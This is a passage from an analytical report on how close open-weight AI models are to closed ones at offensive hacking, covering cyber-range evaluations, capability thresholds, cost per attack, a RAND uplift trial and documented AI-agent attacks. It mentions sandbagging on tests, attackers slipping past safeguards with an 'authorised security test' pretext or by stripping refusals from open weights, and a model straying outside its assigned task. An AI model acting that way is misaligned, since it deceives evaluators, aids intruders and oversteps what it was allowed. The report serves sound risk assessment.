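Newer models have made the reassuring part of the result out of date. OpenAI has since rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the higher "Critical" level for a model called Astra. Both models are closed, but the open-weight GLM-5.2 can already complete part of the attack on The Last Ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the agents of April 2026 make hacking abilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 did.

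The study is still a good example of how to test an open-weight release, but its finding that extra training added little shouldn't be assumed to hold for newer models. gpt-oss failed mainly because it was a poor agent, and an attacker who starts with a better agent may gain more from the same effort.

### Why a low score offers little assurance

An attacker can keep running a model past the point where a test stops. To measure how much this matters, researchers at AISI gave ten models far more computing power than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt on 71 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). All ten were still improving when they reached the limit.

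To decide whether a model was still improving, they compared its score at the full budget with its score at half:

*g* = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) / log<sub>10</sub> 2

Here *y* is the percentage of attempts that have succeeded by a given number of tokens, and *g* is the rate of improvement per tenfold increase in budget. If 60% of attempts had succeeded by 25 million tokens and 63% by 50 million, *g* would be about 10 percentage points. The researchers counted anything below 1 as weak growth. They recommend publishing the whole curve rather than a single score, because it shows what attackers could do with budgets ranging from little money to a lot.

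Newer models also usually made better use of large token budgets. A test with a small fixed budget may therefore miss more of each new generation's ability and understate how fast the danger is growing. Criminals could afford the larger budgets. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on one of its ranges cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's comparison of open and closed models allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the narrow tasks, and it made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' best performance, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

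More computing power helps with some cyber tasks more than others. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, rose unevenly as spending increased. Higher spending brought no meaningful improvement on a benchmark in which models investigate attacks. This is a single comparison, but it suggests that a larger budget could favour attackers over defenders.

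Tools can also improve after release. Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University tested models on ten simulated networks with 25 to 50 machines each. The models failed almost completely until the researchers added Incalmo, a toolkit that translates a model's plan of attack into the necessary commands. With Incalmo and no change to their weights, the models fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised four more. A developer who had tested the same models before the toolkit existed would have concluded that they were nearly harmless.

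Some models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. OpenAI calls deliberate underperformance "sandbagging", and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires evaluators either to find a way around it or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability.

These problems have worse consequences for open-weight models. If a new toolkit makes a released model dangerous, Tse and colleagues can only recommend responses by the rest of society, such as better defences. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) raises the possibility that evaluations are better at detecting danger than at showing that a model is safe. That seems right for hacking, because a working exploit proves that the model can write one, while a failed attempt may only mean that the tester stopped too soon. A developer of open-weight models therefore needs a safety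 margin between the highest score in testing and the level it considers dangerous.

### Writing a threshold

De Gregorio's example of a high-risk capability is consistent success at automatically writing exploits for critical vulnerabilities. Nearly every term in this example needs a definition before testers can use it.

"Consistent" is the hardest term, because an unreliable model can still be dangerous if attempts are cheap. Suppose a model takes control of the parcel company's server in 5% of independent attempts. The chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%. An attacker who practises on a private copy of the software can ignore the failures. Consistency matters much more when the attacker has one chance against a monitored live system. A threshold should therefore probably set a maximum cost per success and treat the success rate per attempt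 as a secondary measure.

Small tests can also miss dangerous capabilities. If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, by the usual 95% standard. Showing that a model rarely succeeds takes many more attempts than showing that it can succeed.

"Automated" should mean without hints, because success on OpenAI's cyber ranges came only with them. "Exploit" should mean taking control of the program rather than crashing it, except for flaws where a crash is almost equivalent to control. "Critical" refers to the damage a flaw could do, and a critical flaw may be easy to exploit, so the test needs flaws that are difficult as well as serious. The flaws should also be recent or unpublished, because a model may have seen exploits for famous old ones in its training data.

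A usable threshold might be that the model takes control of at least 5 out of 50 well-protected programs whose flaws it has not seen before, without human help and for under $1,000 each. Testers would first remove the model's refusals and spend up to $1 million improving it. These numbers are only illustrations. Choosing real ones requires deciding how much harm is acceptable, and benchmark results cannot determine this. De Gregorio suggests using OCCULT or the framework of Rodriguez and colleagues for the assessment. R1's 90% on OCCULT's questions would not show whether it meets this threshold, but the DeepMind challenges in the Rodriguez framework at least include writing exploits.

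Developers' own thresholds use more words and fewer numbers. The table compares De Gregorio's example with the two levels in OpenAI's framework and the aim of Amazon's framework. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| De Gregorio's example | Consistently automate exploits for critical vulnerabilities | Limits on release |
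| OpenAI, High | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice | Strong safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, produce working zero-day exploits of all severities for many well-protected critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
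| Amazon | Significantly lower the barrier to entry for attackers | No deployment |

De Gregorio's example resembles the second half of OpenAI's definition of High capability. OpenAI can release a High model behind monitoring and account checks, but an open-weight developer would in practice have to keep the model's weights private unless it had safeguards that survive tampering.

Terms such as "reasonably well-protected" leave a lot to the judgement of the company that wants to sell the model, but unlike a fixed score, they do not become obsolete when models saturate a benchmark. OpenAI used its judgement cautiously with Astra, acting because its tests and experts could not rule out the Critical level, without waiting for proof that the model had reached it. That standard suits open weights well because nobody can correct a mistaken release. However, the framework may not last, as OpenAI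 was rewriting it by 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Some developers compare their model with those already available. The security company Orange Cyberdefense found that the Swiss open model Apertus 1.5 was of limited use for attacks and clearly less useful than other common open-weight models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the safety team saw no reason to block the release, partly because the model didn't follow output formats reliably enough for automated attacks, a weakness that fine-tuning might fix.

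Comparing a new model with those already released keeps a developer from withholding a model that would make no difference to attackers. But used alone, this test lets the danger rise without limit. If each release is only slightly better at hacking than the last, every one passes, yet after ten releases attackers have a far stronger tool. Wallace and colleagues warned of this in their gpt-oss study and recommended also looking at absolute risk. A fixed baseline would help. When OpenAI decides which dangers to track, it asks whether people could have caused the same harm without advanced AI, using tools such as those available in 2021. Newer open-weight models don't become part of that baseline, however many people have downloaded them.

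## How close are open-weight models to the best closed models at hacking?

Closed models give some warning of what criminals will later be able to download. In mid-2026 the best open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, and in several tests that autumn they came within a few percentage points of closed models or beat them. They were much further behind at writing complete exploits and finishing long attacks, the two abilities that matter most for a threshold like De Gregorio's.

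### A lag measured in months

AISI measures the gap in time by finding a closed model that performs about as well as the open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026 it published this comparison for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of the 70 narrow tasks. Of these tasks, 18 are in the easiest group, 25 are for people with one to three years of security experience, 19 are for people with three to ten years, and 8 are in the hardest group.

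GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Each open-weight model also matched the same closed models when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task.

AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a simulated company, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled about where Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, had stopped. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best hacking models even when it was new. The lag of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which was further behind on long attacks. AISI gives these results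 less weight because it has only a few cyber ranges.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag had shrunk. Other evaluators got similar results for 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6. SaferAI, a non-profit, found it a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

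Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated a lag of 5.7 months with a different method. It used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts to work out each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a horizon of about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. The horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Because the lag is equally long, these figures imply that the best open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones could.

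A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability. If the closed models' time horizon doubles every eight months, a model eight months behind can handle tasks half as long. The gap is just as large for a model 4.7 months behind if the doubling time is 4.7 months. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

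The lag also differs from the time criminals have to wait. Commey distinguishes between the gap in release dates, the time a group needs to find a substitute, and actual attacks. A gang might need weeks to get a huge open-weight model running, or it might have found a way around a closed model's safeguards months before.

### Kimi K3 and the step to a complete exploit

Closed models made a large jump in April 2026, when Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI reported that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI warned that its lag study couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump. Moonshot's Kimi K3 offered an early test of this in July.

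*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models. On The Last Ones, a multi-step attack test, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was five months older, so its lag was still within AISI's range for the gap between open and closed models. But the best closed models had advanced about 12 steps in those five months.

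The two agencies also used ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published in May 2026. Kummer explains in *ExploitBench* that its designers thought too many tests checked only whether a model had found a crash, and wanted to measure how far it could get towards an exploit. The benchmark uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and builds the most powerful exploit it can.

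On ExploitBench, a model first tries to make the program run the faulty code and crash. It then tries to read and change the program's memory at will, redirect the program to different instructions, and finally make it run any code the attacker chooses. This last stage, called arbitrary code execution, corresponds to taking over the parcel company's server. CAISI checks for 16 signs of progress on each of the 41 flaws and reports the share of all these signs that the model achieves.

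Because of this partial credit, K3 scored 32% even though it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws. The best models achieved it on an average of 20. The difference may reflect a gap in K3's cyber training. V8 is also very well protected, so a model that fails there might still take over a neglected web server.

CAISI's earlier report on GLM-5.2 contains these scores for ExploitBench and for CTF-Archive, a set of difficult capture-the-flag puzzles:

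| Model | Weights | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | 65.6% |

GPT-5.5 was ahead of Mythos Preview on the puzzles but far behind it on exploits, so the ranking depends on the test even among closed models. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the assessment of K3, a few points higher than in this table, so a difference of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

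For these capability tests, the evaluators switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as filters, which are on in the public versions. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused any of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to check its safeguards. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks either.

### What 400 points means

CAISI combines its benchmarks into a single ability score using a method inspired by item response theory, a technique from educational testing. The method estimates each task's difficulty from which models solve it, and each model's ability from the difficulty of the tasks it solves. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

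Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If model B is *D* points ahead of model A, then:

odds of B = odds of A × 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>

If model A solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1. A model 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1 and solves the task about 91% of the time. A model 200 points ahead has odds of about 3.2 to 1 and solves it about 76% of the time.

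The same lead changes the success rate much less on very easy and very hard tasks. If A solves a task 90% of the time, a model 400 points ahead solves it about 99% of the time. If A solves it 1% of the time, the stronger model solves it 9% of the time. These gaps are only 8 or 9 percentage points, compared with 41 on the medium task. A test made up mostly of easy tasks will therefore make two models look close.

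K3's position on the scale is uncertain because CAISI estimated it from ExploitBench alone, whereas the other models' scores come from more tasks and more kinds of hacking.

### One success in ten

K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of its 10 attempts. By August, four publicly released closed models had also completed it, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. If each K3 attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 52% after 7 attempts and about 90% after 22. At $46 per attempt, AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2, 22 attempts would cost about $1,000.

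This calculation leaves out much of what makes a real attack harder. The simulated network, unlike the parcel company's, resets after every attempt. If the company's staff notice the first intrusion, they can change passwords, block the attacker's connection and watch for the next attempt, making later attempts less likely to succeed. The Last Ones has no such defenders, and its designers built in a route to the end. It also starts the attacker inside the network, and getting in might be the hardest part of a real attack.

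Attempts against a single company may not be independent, even if nobody reacts. Suppose a model can always break into one in ten companies and never into the rest. Trying the parcel company 22 times would then still give a criminal only a 10% chance of success, while trying 22 different companies would give about a 90% chance of getting into at least one. The calculation therefore fits criminals who will attack any company better than those who want a particular victim's data.

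The one-in-ten figure is very rough. With one success in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from below 1% to about 44%.

### Autumn tests with a much smaller gap

The results looked different in November. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, tested models on two simulated company networks and reported the results through Wired. The first network could be reached through a public website. On the second, the model had to break into one company to reach another. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved partners can use, achieved about 81% of the goals, and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%.

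The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* confirms that these figures are averages over the two networks. The gap was larger on the harder network, where OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 goals (87%) and DeepSeek's achieved 21 (68%). If both networks count equally in the averages, DeepSeek's model must have been slightly ahead on the easier one, with about 78% against 75%. With only two networks, a few unusual goals could change the totals.

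Vals AI also runs *CyberBench* (2026), which tests how well models find and repair software flaws. In 60 tasks, the model gets a program's source code and must produce an input that crashes the program, without being given a description of the flaw. In the other 56, it must repair a flaw without breaking anything else. GPT-6 Sol scored 78%, Kimi K3 75% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 74%. The three-point gap between GPT-6 Sol and Kimi K3 amounts to only three or four of the 116 tasks.

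The Israeli company A Security even found open-weight models ahead of closed ones. It generated new web applications with planted flaws and realistic defences, so no model could have seen them in training, and ran each model in its own four-agent attack system. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. Infosecurity Magazine reported that GLM-5.3 averaged 86% and was the only model to find every flaw at least once over three runs. The best of the five closed models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, also averaged 86%.

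Each of these applications had 14 flaws, so 93% is 13 of them and 86% is 12, a lead of one flaw. The test included closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI but none from Anthropic. DeepSeek's model reported flaws outside its assigned task on at least 4.5% of tasks, against less than 2.5% for the others. This weakness matters more to defenders than to criminals, because a security tester who strays onto systems without permission can get into legal trouble.

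Another security company, Hacktron, ran eight models in its own software and counted how many of 15 flaws each found in a small web application. The application's maintainers had published the repairs after the models' training ended. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini concluded in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that the best closed models were still narrowly ahead. A Security and Hacktron both sell tools that can run on different models, so they have a commercial interest in the finding that the choice of model matters little.

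### Why the gap depends on the test

The tests that show small gaps between open and closed models mostly involve short tasks, such as finding a flaw, crashing a program or writing a repair. If most of these tasks are easy for every leading model, the scores will be close together. On CyberGym, which requires crashing a program, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and beat closed models, but it trailed them on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai, the model's developer, reported these scores when it announced a two-week delay in releasing the weights.

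Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. A model with a 98% chance of completing each of 32 steps finishes the whole attack about 52% of the time. At 93% per step, it finishes only about 10% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a model can often retry one that fails, so this calculation doesn't describe how K3 failed. But it shows how two models could score similarly on single tasks and very differently on The Last Ones.

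Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 showed about as much technical skill on short tasks as GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it solved none of the long scenarios in CyScenarioBench, where the three closed models did better. It often finished the reconnaissance or broke into the first machine, then failed to build on that progress in the rest of the attack. Irregular concluded that GLM-5.2 mainly struggled to sustain an attack, rather than lacking sophisticated techniques.

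Refusals can make closed models look less capable than they are. SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, whereas GLM-5.2 refused nothing. Vals counts a refusal on CyberBench as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55% on that benchmark, while a variant labelled CVP, probably the one for vetted security customers, scored 75%. GPT-6 Astra scored 41%, although it had a perfect score on ExploitBench, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. CyberBench is therefore a fair guide to what an ordinary customer can do with a closed model, but it can understate what someone who got past the safeguards could do.

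The software around a model, often called a harness, also affects how well it hacks, as Incalmo did in the tests by Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked Claude Sonnet 5 as 15th of 18 models at hacking, then added an attack harness that brought it close to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Sonnet is a closed model, and the firm didn't test open-weight models with optimised harnesses, though it thinks fully capable combinations of the two already exist.

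Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) makes the stronger claim that smaller open models in sophisticated harnesses can equal the best closed ones. It cites the Czech company Aisle, which reproduced Mythos's vulnerability findings with a smaller, cheaper model. This example supports the claim for finding vulnerabilities, but it doesn't show that a harness could close the whole gap on complete exploits or long attacks.

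Attackers can also combine models, so testing one model at a time would miss some of what they can do. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was weaker than the older GLM 5.1 on ten simulated penetration tests. But V4 Pro approached the problems differently, so the two models together were more capable than either alone.

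### What each attempt costs

Open-weight models are usually much cheaper to run, though not always:

| Test and unit | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, one run of The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro $1.19, GLM-5.2 $46 | Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 about $85 |
| AISI, one task that both models always solved | GLM-5.2 $6.12 | Opus 4.6 $15.17 |
| AISI, one task that both models always solved | DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28 | Opus 4.5 $12.50 |
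| Vals AI, one attack on a simulated network | DeepSeek $2–3 | GPT-6 Sol $17–46 |
| A Security, one confirmed flaw | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash $0.81, GLM-5.3 $10.49 | Gemini 3.8 Flash $9.54, GPT-5.6 Sol $31.85 |
| CyberBench, one test | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash $0.11, Kimi K3 $2.13 | GPT-6 Luna $0.13, GPT-6 Sol $1.34 |

An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

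DeepSeek's models account for most of the large savings. Kimi K3 cost more per test on CyberBench than GPT-6 Sol did, and the closed GPT-6 Luna was nearly as cheap as DeepSeek's model and scored slightly higher. The cost figures are also partly estimates. AISI used advertised prices, although it ran the open-weight models through other providers. A Security counted only the cost of its four attack agents, not the cost of first finding where to look. A criminal with stolen computing power would pay nothing to run the open-weight models.

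### The hardened network of December 2026

By the autumn, the strongest closed models could solve a much harder range than The Last Ones. AISI spent five months building this range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

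Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research networks, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that watches each machine for malicious activity. Nobody planted a route through it. The models' only instruction was to obtain the scrambled form of the research network's administrator password. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes how they formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168.

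The network was still easier to attack than it should have been. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services directly, without passwords. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and there was no security team to respond to alerts. The result shows that these models can do original security research without help, but not that they can avoid being caught by a competent security team.

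AISI's announcement covered three closed models and no open-weight ones, so Zero Energy doesn't measure the gap directly. Irregular's tests give a better idea of how far the closed models had advanced. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.2 had solved nothing on the same benchmark. GPT-6 Astra also solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its ability to evade detection hardly improved.

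Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach a level comparable to Astra's during 2027. He bases this on a lag of four to six months, close to the range AISI published in July. Kimi K3's results give the forecast some support, since it finished The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview first did. But Kimi K3 finished in only one of ten attempts, and its failure to produce a complete exploit on ExploitBench suggests the hardest abilities may take longer to spread.

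Some companies are at risk before then. After K3 succeeded once, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it access and told it to. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's observation that Zero Energy may be better protected than many real networks.

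## How much do open weights add to what attackers can already do?

A criminal who wants to break into the parcel company can already run an older open-weight model, talk a closed model into helping, or use ordinary hacking tools. A new open-weight model adds risk only to the extent that it lets the criminal do something these don't, or do the same things faster, more cheaply or with less chance of being caught. This added risk is the model's marginal risk.

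### Comparing two worlds

To estimate marginal risk, a regulator compares the harm to expect if a developer publishes the weights with the harm to expect if it doesn't:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

If intruders would break into ten companies next year without the release and twelve with it, the marginal risk is two break-ins. Investigators might find that the intruders used the new model in five of the twelve, but in three of those they would have got in some other way. Counting every attack that involved the model would overstate its effect. The marginal risk can also be negative, because the parcel company's programmers get the model too and may use it to repair flaws that an attacker would have used.

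People would still misuse closed models if an open-weight model were not released. Underground markets sell jailbroken versions of the leading models, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). Some attackers also seem to use AI accounts hijacked from companies, Cisco's threat researchers told Axios for *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). If a closed model already does what an attacker wants, an equally capable open-weight model adds only freedom from the provider's control.

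### Novices, criminal groups and states

Novices have the most to gain from a capable model because they lack the skills it supplies, but they are also the least able to run a large one. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios in July 2026 that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models take considerable expertise and computing power. A novice can instead rent access to an open-weight model from a host, but the host can then monitor their use and ban them.

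A criminal group can probably find someone to set up a server for an open-weight model. Open weights appeal to these groups partly for commercial reasons. Criminals already buy malicious chatbots, jailbreak prompts and stolen account keys from each other. An analyst at the security company Halcyon explained in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* that they can use GLM-5.2 to make their own versions of these products. They also stop depending on accounts that a provider might close halfway through an attack. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* describes AI as speeding up ransomware groups' existing work without transforming it, but predicts that defenders will find abuse harder to detect when attackers run and customise the models themselves.

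States employ specialists who can write exploits without AI, so they gain mainly speed, scale and secrecy from open weights. An intelligence agency that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to reveal its targets to a foreign company. A government with advanced AI companies at home could probably get a model from them whether or not they publish the weights. A release may therefore add more for states without such companies.

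### RAND's trial with 157 people

Researchers can give AI to some people and withhold it from others, although they can't observe the same year both with and without a release. AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to do this in a randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*).

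The participants ranged from novices to people with technical training, and half of them had AI tools. They worked on challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The challenges included three attack chains of different difficulty, in which participants had to work through an attack from start to finish. The models, all closed, were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

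On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. The speed differences and most of the completion differences weren't statistically significant.

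The trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. If half of the participants were novices, each arm would have had about 39 novices, and the 18-point difference would have a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. Aguirre and colleagues therefore call it limited evidence that novices gain more. The result for the harder chains is more informative. Almost nobody in either group succeeded, so the help wasn't enough, at least for these people and these models.

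Novices gained most from the AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. That matters for a criminal who would otherwise give up on attacking the parcel company after an hour, even if the model can't help them complete the attack.

Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up attempts. These refusals slowed people down, so a model without them might have helped a little more. But the trial probably overstates what one more model would add, because it compared people who had AI with people who had none, while real attackers who lack the newest model can still use the previous one.

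### The same challenges with an agent

RAND then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Sperisen and colleagues found that the agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the trial had up to eight hours and mostly failed the harder challenges. The researchers gave the agent simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and intervened only when a process got stuck.

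The agent used newer models than the trial did, and it could run commands itself, read the results and try again. A chatbot in the trial could only advise a person, who then had to understand the advice and carry it out. The follow-up changed both the models and their ability to act, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. In one case, a model also built on progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. A real attacker might find a similar opening on a machine whose owner hadn't fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

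Sperisen and colleagues conclude that unskilled novices can already exploit many unrepaired systems, or will be able to very soon. They also warn that the study's challenges had no active defenders and that the study did not account for how AI might help defenders.

Both RAND studies used closed models, so we can only infer what they imply for open-weight models from how far those lag behind closed ones. Since GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks but not on its long attack, it could probably have solved many of RAND's challenges, though perhaps not the hardest chain. RAND would have to repeat the test with an open-weight model to confirm this.

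Even if GLM-5.2 could solve them all, it would add less risk from novices than the follow-up suggests, because anyone could already pay for Opus 4.6, which did the work after simple prompting. In June, GLM-5.2 gave novices much the same ability without a provider who could ban them.

### Which models attackers used

Security companies documented several attacks in 2026 in which AI agents did much of the work. In two of the best-known attacks, nobody but the attackers knows which model the agents ran on.

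| Attack | Main model | Were the weights public? |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's government | Not identified | Unknown |
| JadePuffer ransomware | Not identified | Unknown |
| Lone hacker, at least 14 companies | Claude Opus 4.5 | No |
| Chinese-speaking hacker, seven vulnerabilities | DeepSeek | Yes, but the hacker may have used DeepSeek's own service |

In August, the Israeli security company Dream reported the attack on Taiwan. Liu's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* describes how a system of up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 accounts and took 2,500 personnel records over four days in July. The agents also attacked the nuclear safety agency, government IT suppliers and at least seven energy companies.

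The open-source parts that Dream named in this attack were Hermes and OpenClaw, which are programs that let an AI model act as an agent, not models themselves. Some news reports, including CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, described it as an attack with open-source models. Dream couldn't tell which model was behind the programs, according to Infobae's *Hackers vinculados al régimen chino usaron agentes de IA para vulnerar sistemas* (2026). The attackers got past the model's safeguards by presenting the work as an authorised security test. Someone who holds the weights can remove refusals altogether, so the use of a pretext points slightly towards a closed model or an unmodified open-weight one.

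The attack was also less automatic than some headlines implied. In *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, Blanchard and Satter (2026) report that Taiwan's digital ministry said the hackers combined manual work with AI agents, and that a researcher at the security company Semgrep said a capable person must have chosen the targets and set the goal. Dream, which sells cyber defence, declined to share its data with Blanchard and Satter. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты самостоятельно провели 12 волн атак на госсистемы Тайваня, взломав 85 аккаунтов*, citing Dream's own report, says the AI found possible flaws in sample code for the government's login system, but none led to a confirmed break-in; the hackers got in by much more ordinary means.

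Dream said that building a system this effective takes more work than just running a model. Anthropic likewise expects the software built around a model to set the most dangerous attackers apart from the rest. If both are right, downloading the weights gives a novice only one part of what the Taiwan attackers had.

The cloud-security company Sysdig gave the name JadePuffer to an attacker whose AI agent carried out a ransomware attack. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) describes how the agent broke into one server, moved on to a company's database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted whole databases. After one login failed, it had a working fix in 31 seconds. Sysdig couldn't see how the attacker had set up the agent and never identified the model. But Clark points out that an attacker who runs an agent on stolen access to an AI service pays almost nothing, and this agent searched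 its first victim for keys to such services, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and DeepSeek's. The case therefore gives no particular reason to blame open weights.

Clark considers none of the individual techniques new or sophisticated. The extortion was also badly done. The agent never saved the encryption key, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records by paying. The payment address appears as an example in Bitcoin's documentation, so the model may have repeated it from there. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) argues that an unskilled person was still directing the model. The victim still lost the data. Sysdig (2026) reported that by 20 July the attacker had returned with ransomware that destroys trained AI models.

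The lone hacker is the best-documented case, because he left his AI agents' records on a server he had broken into. The server's owner passed them to security researchers at OALABS, who recovered more than 1,000 sessions and evidence of break-ins at 14 or more companies. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that he used Claude Opus 4.5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-5.2-Codex. Both are closed, so open weights played no part in what these two models did.

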